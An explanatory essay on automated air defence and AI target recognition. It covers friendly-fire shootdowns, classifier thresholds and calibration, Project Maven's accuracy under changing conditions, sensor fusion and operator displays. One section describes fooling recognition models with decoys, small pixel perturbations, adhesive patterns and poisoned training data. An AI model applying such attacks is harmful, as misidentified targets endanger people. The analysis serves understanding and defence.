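With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, a large share of alarms will be false even if the software is very accurate. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. An operator told that the software is right 99.99% of the time would probably not expect this. Two aircraft were actually shot down, or about one per 20,000 flights.

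Hawley had warned of trouble in 1992, in an unpublished paper on automation in air defence. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. It taught them to trust the system without question. Training relied on what the Army's own board called "rote drills", and crews counted as ready if they performed the procedures correctly. Hawley argues that such crews become as brittle as the software, because they have never practised the unusual cases in which the software is likely to be wrong.

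Supervising an automated system is also hard to do well. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers reliable human supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more operator involvement and control. These positions are compatible only if the extra involvement comes with better displays and much better training, and by Hawley's account the training fell short. The Army added cases like those from Iraq and taught operators to question the software's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially. In 2017 he reported that crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

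### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was directing air defence for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Shortly before midnight UTC, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

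Most of the cruiser's means of recognising the jets were working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on intermittent IFF failures, in which the system displayed out-of-date replies or failed to match IFF data with other tracking data. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also deteriorated. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

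The ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to the newspaper Air Force Times. The jets were then identified as cruise missiles, but neither account makes clear whether a person or an Aegis rule did this. The crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed and that Link 16 and IFF were working, but IFF was down.

Because of that gap in their knowledge, the crews could not judge how strongly a missing reply suggested a missile. Suppose a working IFF system gets an answer from 99 of every 100 friendly jets. A cruise missile never answers, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a faulty system gets no answer from half of the friendly jets, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. The display looks the same in both cases, so a crew has to know the condition of the equipment to tell whether silence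 is strong or very weak evidence of a missile.

The ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been, and a call came over the radio: "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Most of that delay came after both missiles had left the ship, so it cannot explain the loss of the first jet. But the crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and during the delay no order from the battle watch captain protected the aircraft still in the air.

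Investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The cruiser had sailed with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days beforehand. A strike group official complained that their joint exercise lasted two days, which left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

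U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, which makes the accident sound more like a failure of people than it was. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting fixing Aegis problems. The crew could not have repaired the software during an attack, but someone could have told them not to rely on it.

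### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The shooter may have been a fighter rather than a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

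If a fighter pilot fired, the case is of little use for judging automated air defence. The official record does not establish whether one did. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, noted in September that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

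The United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary military finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", so this loss does not involve a ship or ground battery either.

### Would a human in the loop have prevented these losses?

The causes differ a good deal between the four engagements with a published inquiry.

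| | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 over Iraq | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine classification | No | Yes | Yes, a false missile track | Not established |
| Correct data misread | Yes, the altitude | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Identification equipment | One stray IFF reply | Mode IV unreliable across the force | Mode IV unreliable across the force | IFF and Link 16 faulty, watch unaware of the IFF failure |
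| Training and staffing | Inexperienced officer in a key post | Crews taught to trust the software | Crews taught to trust the software | Little time with the strike group |
| Who decided to fire | The captain | Unclear from the public record | Software, after an order meant as preparation | The captain |

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each made the decision to fire, so having a human in the loop did not prevent those shootings. On the Vincennes, people introduced the worst errors. A machine that used only the recorded altitude, speed and Mode III code might not have fired on Flight 655. But an automatic rule that acted on the track's identity would also have fired, because the crew had labelled the track an F-14.

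The shootdown of the F/A-18 over Iraq is the best case for requiring human approval before launch. The tactical director wanted to prepare the launchers, but the system fired automatically once they were ready. If it had required a separate order to launch, it would not have fired then. The director might still have given that order a few seconds later, since his screen showed a ballistic missile, but he would have known that he was deciding to fire.

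The software labelled the Tornado a missile and proposed it as a target. IFF was unreliable, and the battery had a poor view of the wider air battle. An operator with only the missile label to go on could do little except agree with it. A call to someone following the coalition's flights might have saved the aircraft.

Suppose an operator with separate evidence catches nine in ten false alarms, while an operator who has only the same on-screen label to go on catches one in ten. With the four false alarms from the earlier example, the first operator would leave 0.4 wrong shots on average and the second 3.6, although both arrangements put a human in the loop. These catch rates are invented, and laboratory experiments give a better idea of how often people catch a machine's errors.

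These cases also make human judgment look worse than it is, because inquiries examine the shots that crews fired. When an operator rechecks a supposed missile and holds fire, the only record may be a line in a log. The crew of the Sides appears to have judged correctly, but people remember this mainly because the crew of the Vincennes did not. Without a count of the wrong engagements that operators stopped, nobody can work out how much protection human approval usually gives.

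Requiring approval can also make a defence too slow. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign and hit no more friendly aircraft, but he points out that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

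## How does a learned model recognise a target, and how does it fail?

Older written rules use speed and height limits, which are little help in recognising a parked tank. Nobody has managed to write rules that distinguish tanks from trucks at every angle, in every light and behind every kind of tree, so developers train a model on examples instead. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers show the model many images and correct its wrong answers, and the model develops its own procedure through this training.

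### From picture to track

To train a model, people first draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and label it. The work is tedious and they make mistakes. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, first used volunteers from the armed services. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that their labels were inconsistent and that some volunteers scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

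A model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it processes an image, a formula measures how far its output is from the correct label, and the software changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, some parts of the model respond to edges and others to combinations of edges, such as the outline of a wheel or a gun barrel. Nobody chooses these features, so a model can also learn to rely on something irrelevant that often appears alongside the target. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports that several public collections of drone video have timestamps and aiming marks printed over the picture. A model might use these as cues instead of the drone.

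Recognition has two parts, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, calls detection and classification. Detection finds the part of the image that may contain a target, and classification decides what kind of target it is. For classification, a model typically produces a raw number for each class it knows and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

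score for a class = e^(its raw number) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes.

If the raw numbers are 4 for a tank, 2 for a truck and 1 for a bus, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software reports a tank if the tank score exceeds a threshold that somebody has set.

This arithmetic also explains one kind of confident error. Suppose the camera captures a combine harvester, and the training images included none. The three scores must still add up to 1. If the harvester's shape produces raw numbers of 5, 1 and 0, its score for "tank" is 0.98. Some models score each class separately, so every score can be low, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high one.

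Video adds another step, called tracking. When Maven's first algorithms were deployed to Somalia, they judged each frame separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A tracker reduces this problem by predicting where each object should appear in the next frame, matching new detections to the prediction and keeping the track through a few misses. If a detector finds a vehicle in 60% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of at least one detection in five frames is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But misses are rarely independent, because a branch that hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

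### Moving the threshold

Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Tanks found, of 20 | Other vehicles flagged, of 980 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 90% | 27% | 94.9% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 60% | 98.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 98.8% |

Recall is the share of real tanks that the model finds. Precision is the share of its "tank" reports that are correct. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 stops the model from reporting 47 other vehicles as tanks, but it also makes the model miss eight more tanks. No setting avoids both errors, and the best choice depends on how the reports are used. An analyst with time to check every report might prefer 0.5. That setting would be unacceptable on a weapon that attacks whatever the model reports, because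 it would attack those 47 vehicles too.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the least useful of the three measures here. A model that never reported a tank would classify 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly and score 98%, which is higher than the accuracy in the first row. The Department of Defense's guidebook similarly warns about accuracy, and also about formulas that merge precision and recall into one number, because they treat the two as equally important. It recommends that testers check that the developers' choice matches what the soldiers need.

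Averages over several classes can mislead in the same way. *UAVD-Mamba* (2025) lists results for a standard detector on drone photographs of vehicles, using a measure that summarises precision and recall across thresholds. The detector averaged 75%, with 96% on cars and 95% on buses but 56% on vans and 54% on freight vehicles, its two weakest classes. Detectors tend to do worst on classes that have few training examples or resemble other classes, and some important military targets are both rare and easy to confuse with ordinary trucks.

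### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the model is right only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct, about 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and so on. The formula for the scores does not guarantee calibration, though people naturally read the scores as probabilities of being right.

Testers check calibration by grouping answers with similar scores and counting how many are right. Suppose a model gives 200 vehicles in summer images a "tank" score of about 0.9, and 180 of them are tanks. The model is well calibrated at that score. If the same test on winter images finds only 90 tanks among 200, the screen still shows 0.9 for a vehicle that has a 45% chance of being a tank.

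A common way to correct a model that is regularly overconfident is to divide all its raw numbers by a constant before converting them. With a constant of 2, the tank in the earlier example scores 0.63 instead of 0.84, and the order of the classes stays the same. But developers choose the constant using data they already have, so a correction that works for summer images may be wrong in winter or in a place where tanks are much rarer.

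### New places, seasons and cameras

Lenhard and her colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained two generations of a widely used detector, in several sizes, to find drones in thermal video. Even the best version missed more than 40% of the drones. It did worst with very small drones, cluttered urban backgrounds and thermal crossover, when an object and its background are at nearly the same temperature. The choice of training data affected performance more than the model's size or generation. A model trained on one data collection might work on another, even when a model trained on the second failed on the first.

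Differences between cameras probably explain part of this. Many thermal cameras adjust contrast frame by frame, and some sharpen the picture or add artificial colours, so the same drone can look different in images from two cameras side by side. These were research models with default settings. A company that tuned a detector for one camera would probably get better results, at least with that camera.

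Performance can also vary a lot within one war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general image model on images of military vehicles taken from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, depending on video quality. The average, about 71%, is not representative of any of the three. The test used only 289 images and a model with no special military training, so it is weak evidence about the best military software, but it shows how much a result can depend on which video testers choose.

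Radar has a similar problem with clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves, ground and rain. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that learned detectors have outperformed conventional ones in complex scenes, but lose performance when the clutter differs from that in their training data. Conventional detectors have a similar weakness, because they rely on a statistical description of the clutter that may not match the actual clutter.

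### How accurate is Maven?

In 2024 the press reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven's software. This comparison, which people still quote, describes an early version of the software and does not show how many false reports either side made or how long the soldiers took. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline and found it hard to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than people. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software could search areas far too large for human analysts and pass what it found to people to check.

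Manson reported in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine. There, the software failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms.

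These percentages do not form a single series because they measure different things. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That figure measures precision, while the share of objects identified is closer to recall. A model with poor precision can still be useful. During a live raid in Somalia, one of those early algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

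More recent claims are vaguer. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Manson describes a demonstration in which an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer, but also reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Maven has improved since 2022, but these accounts do not allow a fair comparison with the soldiers' 84%.

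### Deceiving the model

A decoy works because the model has learned only what targets look like. In a 2020 exercise, soldiers and marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable stood in for a real tank, and the algorithm did what the exercise required, but an enemy could use the same inflatable to attract a missile. Camouflage helps real targets avoid recognition by hiding or breaking up the features that the model uses.

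Armies have long used both tricks against human observers. A newer method exploits the arithmetic inside the model. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes each one by only 0.01, which a person might not notice. If each change raises the raw number for "truck" by 0.0005, that number rises by 10,000 × 0.0005, or 5, in total. In the earlier example the tank led the truck by only 2, so the model would now report a truck.

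An attacker on a battlefield usually can't edit the camera's image, but can paint the object or attach something to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape led software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A pattern for a vehicle is harder to design because it has to work from many angles and distances, through dust, and on a camera the attacker may never have examined. An attacker who has captured the weapon can test patterns on its model.

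Attackers can also interfere during training through data poisoning, altering images or labels so that the model learns a chosen mistake, such as treating a certain kind of civilian vehicle as military. Developers who rely on public footage are exposed to this risk. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025), for instance, describes a test collection of 18,421 frames gathered from Telegram, X and YouTube, where anyone can post a video. There is no sign that anyone tampered with those frames, but tampering would be difficult to rule out in a large collection of this kind.

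Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for keeping people involved partly because they can recognise attacks that algorithms miss. The argument is persuasive when the attack is tape on a road sign, provided the person sees the sign and not just the software's label. It is weaker when the attack is a good inflatable tank, which may fool the person too.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

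Developers normally set aside 10 to 30% of their labelled images and test the finished model on them. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images. But if all the images were collected in summer, the test doesn't show how well the model works in other seasons. The test can also be too easy if almost identical frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets. Lenhard and her colleagues avoided this by putting each video sequence entirely in one set.

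Even under constant conditions, testers need many images to show that errors are rare. A model that averages one error per 100 images has about a 5% chance of making none on 300 images. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent images, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 images without an error.

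They would then have to repeat this for other conditions. Four seasons, five kinds of terrain, six kinds of weather, three sensors, ten distances and 20 types of vehicle make 72,000 combinations. At 300 images each, that is more than 21 million images, not counting smoke, damage or camouflage. Engineers testing a conventional system also test only a sample of conditions, but they can often assume that a machine that works at 10 and 20 kilometres will work at 15. That assumption is less safe with a learned model. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that small changes in input can cause large changes in output, and that thorough traditional testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

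Simulated images can fill some of the gaps, but a model trained on them may learn a regularity of the simulator, such as unnaturally clean shadows, that real images lack. Nobody knows beforehand which regularities the model will use, so testers still need real images for comparison.

Alblas and her colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to automate the search for conditions that cause errors. They used one model to group similar test images and another to describe what each group had in common. The method found problems that the researchers had deliberately added in a test with photographs of dogs, but with military vehicles the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers concluded that the method could eventually speed up inspection but could not yet replace it.

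### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic use. It requires a set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. This set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and should grow over time. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble both the training data and the place where the system will operate. It also requires tests of evasion, which means fooling the finished model, and of data poisoning.

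Testing is supposed to continue after the system enters service. Testers must make it possible to promptly detect drift, a gradual or sudden change that makes incoming data unlike the training data. They must also support ways to raise an alarm, disengage the system, or return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

These demands are sensible, but each programme's requirements set the pass mark, and the methods were unfinished when the guidance appeared. The February 2025 guidebook notes that the department had not yet issued official guidance on how to meet its rules for approving training data. In September 2025 the department added a separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. NGA created evaluation criteria and a standard information sheet for its models, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency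 had accredited two models, one of them in Maven.

### Retraining, extra sensors and refusing to answer

Retraining is the most direct fix when conditions have changed. The recovery in Ukraine shows that it can work, but someone had to notice the failure, then collect and label new images during the war. Retraining also changes the model's parameters, which may make it worse at something it did well before, so testers have to check the old conditions again.

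The failure is hard to notice because incoming images have no labels to check the model's answers against. *Label-Free Performance Estimation* proposes estimating a radar detector's performance from unlabelled echoes and retraining it only when the estimate drops substantially. The paper warns that detectors with the same design and training data may make the same errors when conditions change. Agreement between such detectors is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

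A second kind of sensor gives more independent evidence. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 40% of targets and each raise a false alarm on 5% of other objects, and their errors are independent. If a report from either is enough, the pair misses only 16% of targets, but false alarms rise to nearly 10%. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but the pair misses 64% of targets. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture or track, can do better than either rule by weighing how strong each signal is. But heavy rain may weaken both sensors together, and a careful enemy can add metal and a heater to an inflatable tank to fool radar and thermal cameras.

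The software can also reject an image that looks too unlike its training data instead of classifying it. This partly answers Americans for Responsible Innovation's argument that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice confident errors as they happen, because a separate monitor can sometimes detect a problem that the class score may not show. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a monitor that measures how degraded an image is. One of the paper's tests sets the alarm to catch 95% of degraded images and counts how many clean images also trigger it.

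Such false refusals can be very common. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared radar images with a reference set of 10,000. For one model, the test flagged between 66% and 75% of the 1,345 images in the original collection as unfamiliar, although the models in the study classified that collection very well on average. A weapon that refused on this basis would reject most of the images it could have handled. With a looser limit, it would refuse less often but let more unfamiliar objects through.

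Refusal also helps only if the system has something safe to do next. Software that sorts satellite images can pass the difficult ones to an analyst. A missile two seconds from impact has no time to consult one, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it should continue, turn towards empty ground or destroy itself.

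## What can an operator understand of what the sensors report?

An operator who must approve an attack often sees little more than a symbol on a map, a label and perhaps a score. The evidence behind the symbol may be a drone's video, a satellite radar image or an intercepted radio signal. Suppose the software reports a rocket launcher parked beside a road, but the object is a lorry carrying steel pipes. The operator might notice the mistake by understanding the scene, the data the software received, or why it gave that answer.

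People can understand one of these without the others. An officer who knows that a building site has just opened nearby may guess correctly about the lorry without seeing any image. An image analyst may read the picture well without knowing about the site. The engineer who trained the software may know that it confuses pipes with launch tubes, but is probably not present.

### Three levels of awareness

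Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out these three levels in 1995. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) gives the example of a commander who perceives the location and type of enemy forces, understands how the arrival of enemy aircraft affects the mission, and predicts where those aircraft will attack.

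Endsley's levels apply to the data and the machine as well as to the scene. For the lorry, full awareness would look like this:

| | Perceiving | Comprehending | Projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | A long vehicle stands beside a road | It is delivering pipes | It will unload and leave |
| The data | The image is 40 minutes old | The vehicle may have moved since | A drone could get a new picture in ten minutes |
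| The machine's answer | The label is "launcher", with a score of 0.9 | The label depends mostly on the long tubes | The software will mislabel other pipe lorries too |

Uncertainty can enter at each level. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US Air Force, describes a model by Endsley and Debra Jones that distinguishes between missing, late or conflicting data, doubt about how software has classified the data, and doubt about what will happen next. A score on a screen usually covers only the classification. If 0.9 really is the chance that the vehicle was a launcher, and there is a 30% chance that it has since driven away, the chance that a launcher is still there is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

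### What each sensor measures

A video camera's pictures are the easiest to read because they record reflected light, which everyone has practice at interpreting. A trained analyst can use shape, colour, shadow and behaviour, such as whether men are lifting pipes off the lorry. How much anyone can see depends on how many pixels cover the target. In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army researcher, measured how much detail observers needed to detect or identify a target half the time. In modern terms, they needed about 2 pixels across its smallest dimension to notice it, 8 to tell a tank from a truck and 13 to name the model.

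Suppose a drone's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 175 metres of ground, so that each pixel covers about 9 centimetres. A lorry is then about 27 pixels wide and easy to make out, but a man's shoulders take up only five or six pixels, and the handle of a shovel is thinner than one. Khyati Singh argues in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) that an operator should know a system's shortcomings, such as an inability to tell a combatant with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. At this resolution, the operator could not tell them apart either. An operator who sees only a map symbol loses even what the video does show, including how the people around the lorry are behaving.

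An infrared camera records heat. A trained operator can use it to find people at night, and can often see that an engine is running or that a vehicle was driven recently. Paint, markings and uniform colours mostly don't show up. Window glass blocks most heat radiation, so the camera shows a car's window rather than the people behind it. Automatic contrast can make a slightly warm object look very hot. When software replaces the picture with a symbol, a launcher with a warm engine looks the same as one that has stood cold for a month.

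A radar track comes from measurements of direction, distance and speed towards or away from the radar. An operator can tell a target's height, course and turns from the track's history, but not its shape. A beam one degree wide is nearly 900 metres across at 50 kilometres, so two aircraft flying close together may produce a single echo. On older screens, operators watched the echoes themselves and learned to recognise rain and jamming by eye.

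Modern displays show an aircraft as a clean symbol, and when the radar misses the aircraft, the software moves the symbol along the predicted course. If a radar scans every 4 seconds and misses three times in a row, an aircraft at 250 metres per second has flown 3 kilometres since the last measurement and may have turned. Unless the display marks the gap, the predicted position looks the same to the operator as a measured one.

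Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite, even at night or through cloud. The radar sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes as though one very long antenna had received them all. The result resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness shows how strongly a surface returns radar waves. Operators need training to read these pictures, in which metal corners look bright, smooth roads look black and tall objects appear to lean towards the radar.

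Moving objects also appear in the wrong place:

displacement = distance to the object × its speed towards the radar ÷ speed of the radar.

If a satellite is travelling at 7.5 kilometres per second and a truck 700 kilometres away is approaching it at 10 metres per second, the truck appears about 930 metres from its true position. An analyst who sees a truck in the middle of a lake can work out that it is probably on the road nearby. An operator who sees only a symbol has no reason to doubt the position, especially if the symbol is in a field.

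Receivers that intercept radio emissions measure frequency, timing and direction. A specialist can often identify a radar's model from its pulse pattern, at distances where no camera could. But the signal provides information only about the transmitter. A launcher with its radios off produces nothing to intercept, a decoy transmitter can imitate a whole battery, and a telephone signal identifies a handset but not the person carrying it. The estimated position is often imprecise too. At 50 kilometres, a one-degree error in direction shifts it by about 870 metres, yet on many maps the resulting dot would look as exact as one from a drone directly overhead.

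Nobody could command a battle from forty raw feeds, so a display has to replace some of the raw data with symbols. Puscas reports that many specialists in cognitive engineering think a well-designed display only hides complexity from the user and does not reduce it. With these five sensors, the display mainly hides the age, precision and origin of the data, and it could show all three in a line of text.

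### How fusion hides a fault

Sensor fusion adds another layer of processing between the measurements and the operator. Suppose a radar image shows the pipe lorry, and a receiver places a military transmitter somewhere within 870 metres of it. That area covers more than 2 square kilometres and could contain dozens of vehicles. The software attributes the transmitter to the lorry, and the screen shows a launcher supported by two sources, but the transmitter is on another vehicle. Neither sensor failed, so an operator who checked each one separately would not find the error.

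Fusion software can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely at first to be a launcher or a lorry, and a "launcher" report is four times as likely when it is a launcher as when it is a lorry. One report makes the odds of a launcher 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second report is a copy of the first that arrived by another data link, the correct figure is still 80%, but software that treats it as independent will show 94%. Another copy would raise that to 98% without any new observation of the vehicle.

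Independent sensors may still share an error. Two drones that both rely on satellite navigation may both place a vehicle 200 metres too far north when an enemy sends false navigation signals. If nine readings also have independent random errors of about 30 metres each, averaging them reduces the random error to about 10 metres but leaves the shared 200 metres. Software that estimates precision from how closely the readings agree will report a position precise to about 10 metres that is about 200 metres off.

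A failed sensor is hard to notice when it looks the same as a sensor that has found nothing, as the crew of the Gettysburg discovered with IFF. A system may also lose its camera, continue on radar alone and keep the label it assigned while the camera was working. Engineers have a good reason to keep the label, since otherwise every brief interruption would erase it, but the operator still needs to know that it dates from before the camera was lost.

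*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises several years of work by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It warns that hidden interactions between components can create unintended risks, and that backup systems added for safety may make the whole system more complex or weaken the operator's oversight. It draws on a study of faulty data by Arthur Holland Michel, who called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR released the study. That seems too strong for the faults described here. Designers can foresee duplicate reports, stale labels and dead sensors, and can list beside each symbol which sensors contributed, when, and whether they share a navigation source or an earlier report.

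### Showing the evidence and the doubt

The simplest remedy is to show operators the raw data that a system has used, so that they can judge its limits. The National Academies report that several researchers, including Endsley, recommend this. It works well for video, but a synthetic aperture radar image helps only operators trained to read it, and a list of radio pulses would help very few people. An image cropped tightly around a supposed launcher can also mislead, because it may leave out the nearby building site that would suggest the object is only pipes.

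Another remedy is to display the system's reasoning and its uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants managed several unmanned vehicles with recommendations from a software agent. Some displays showed only basic information about the agent's plan, some added its reasoning, and some added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. Adding the reasoning raised correct use of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection of bad advice by 12%. Also adding the uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

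That last figure is the encouraging one, because an operator is there to reject bad advice. The National Academies also describe a review of 15 studies that found significant benefits from making automation more transparent. But the studies tested very different kinds of information, and it is easier for an agent to list missing information about a route than for a recogniser to signal uncertainty about an object that was missing from its training images.

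Results for confidence displays are less consistent. Information about uncertainty improved performance in some of the experiments the National Academies reviewed, and helped people take over from the machine, but it did not always improve trust. In an early study, people took longer to decide when the displayed confidence was high, whereas a designer would hope for faster decisions. Puscas doubts that "87% probability" helps much. The operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% might be, and might react differently to "13% uncertain". If the 13% is mostly pipe lorries, telling the operator that would probably be more useful than the number.

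Time limits how much an operator can understand. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which helps a person follow the system as it works, from explanations, which a person generally studies afterwards or during a pause. The committee expected operators in fast operations to depend mainly on the display. Some researchers go further and argue that people in combat will be too busy to review the machine at all, so they must learn how it behaves in training and examine its errors in debriefings. An operator may have time to use both the display and explanations for a parked vehicle, but surely has no time to review the system when a missile leaves only 13 seconds for a useful decision.

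### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

The best-known explanations for image software are heat maps that mark the influential parts of a picture. One method calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score for "launcher", and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Another covers parts of the image and runs the model again. If covering the tubes lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and covering the wheels lowers it only to 0.88, the map marks the tubes.

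Such a map can expose an absurd mistake. If it highlights a timestamp in the corner, the operator should ignore the label. With the pipe lorry, it highlights the pipes, just as it would highlight the tubes on a real launcher, so it may reassure the operator when the label is wrong. The map shows which pixels influenced the label, but not why the model treats them as signs of a launcher or whether it has ever processed a picture of pipes.

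*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured what explanations add to an AI prediction. Participants answered alone, then saw the prediction, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. The explanation did not raise accuracy, which ended at 48.8%, but average confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 after the prediction to 3.81 after the explanation.

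Confidence can also be a poor guide to whether someone has understood. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out a software agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With one kind, more confident participants were right more often, but with another they were right less often. A designer would not have discovered this just by asking users whether they had understood.

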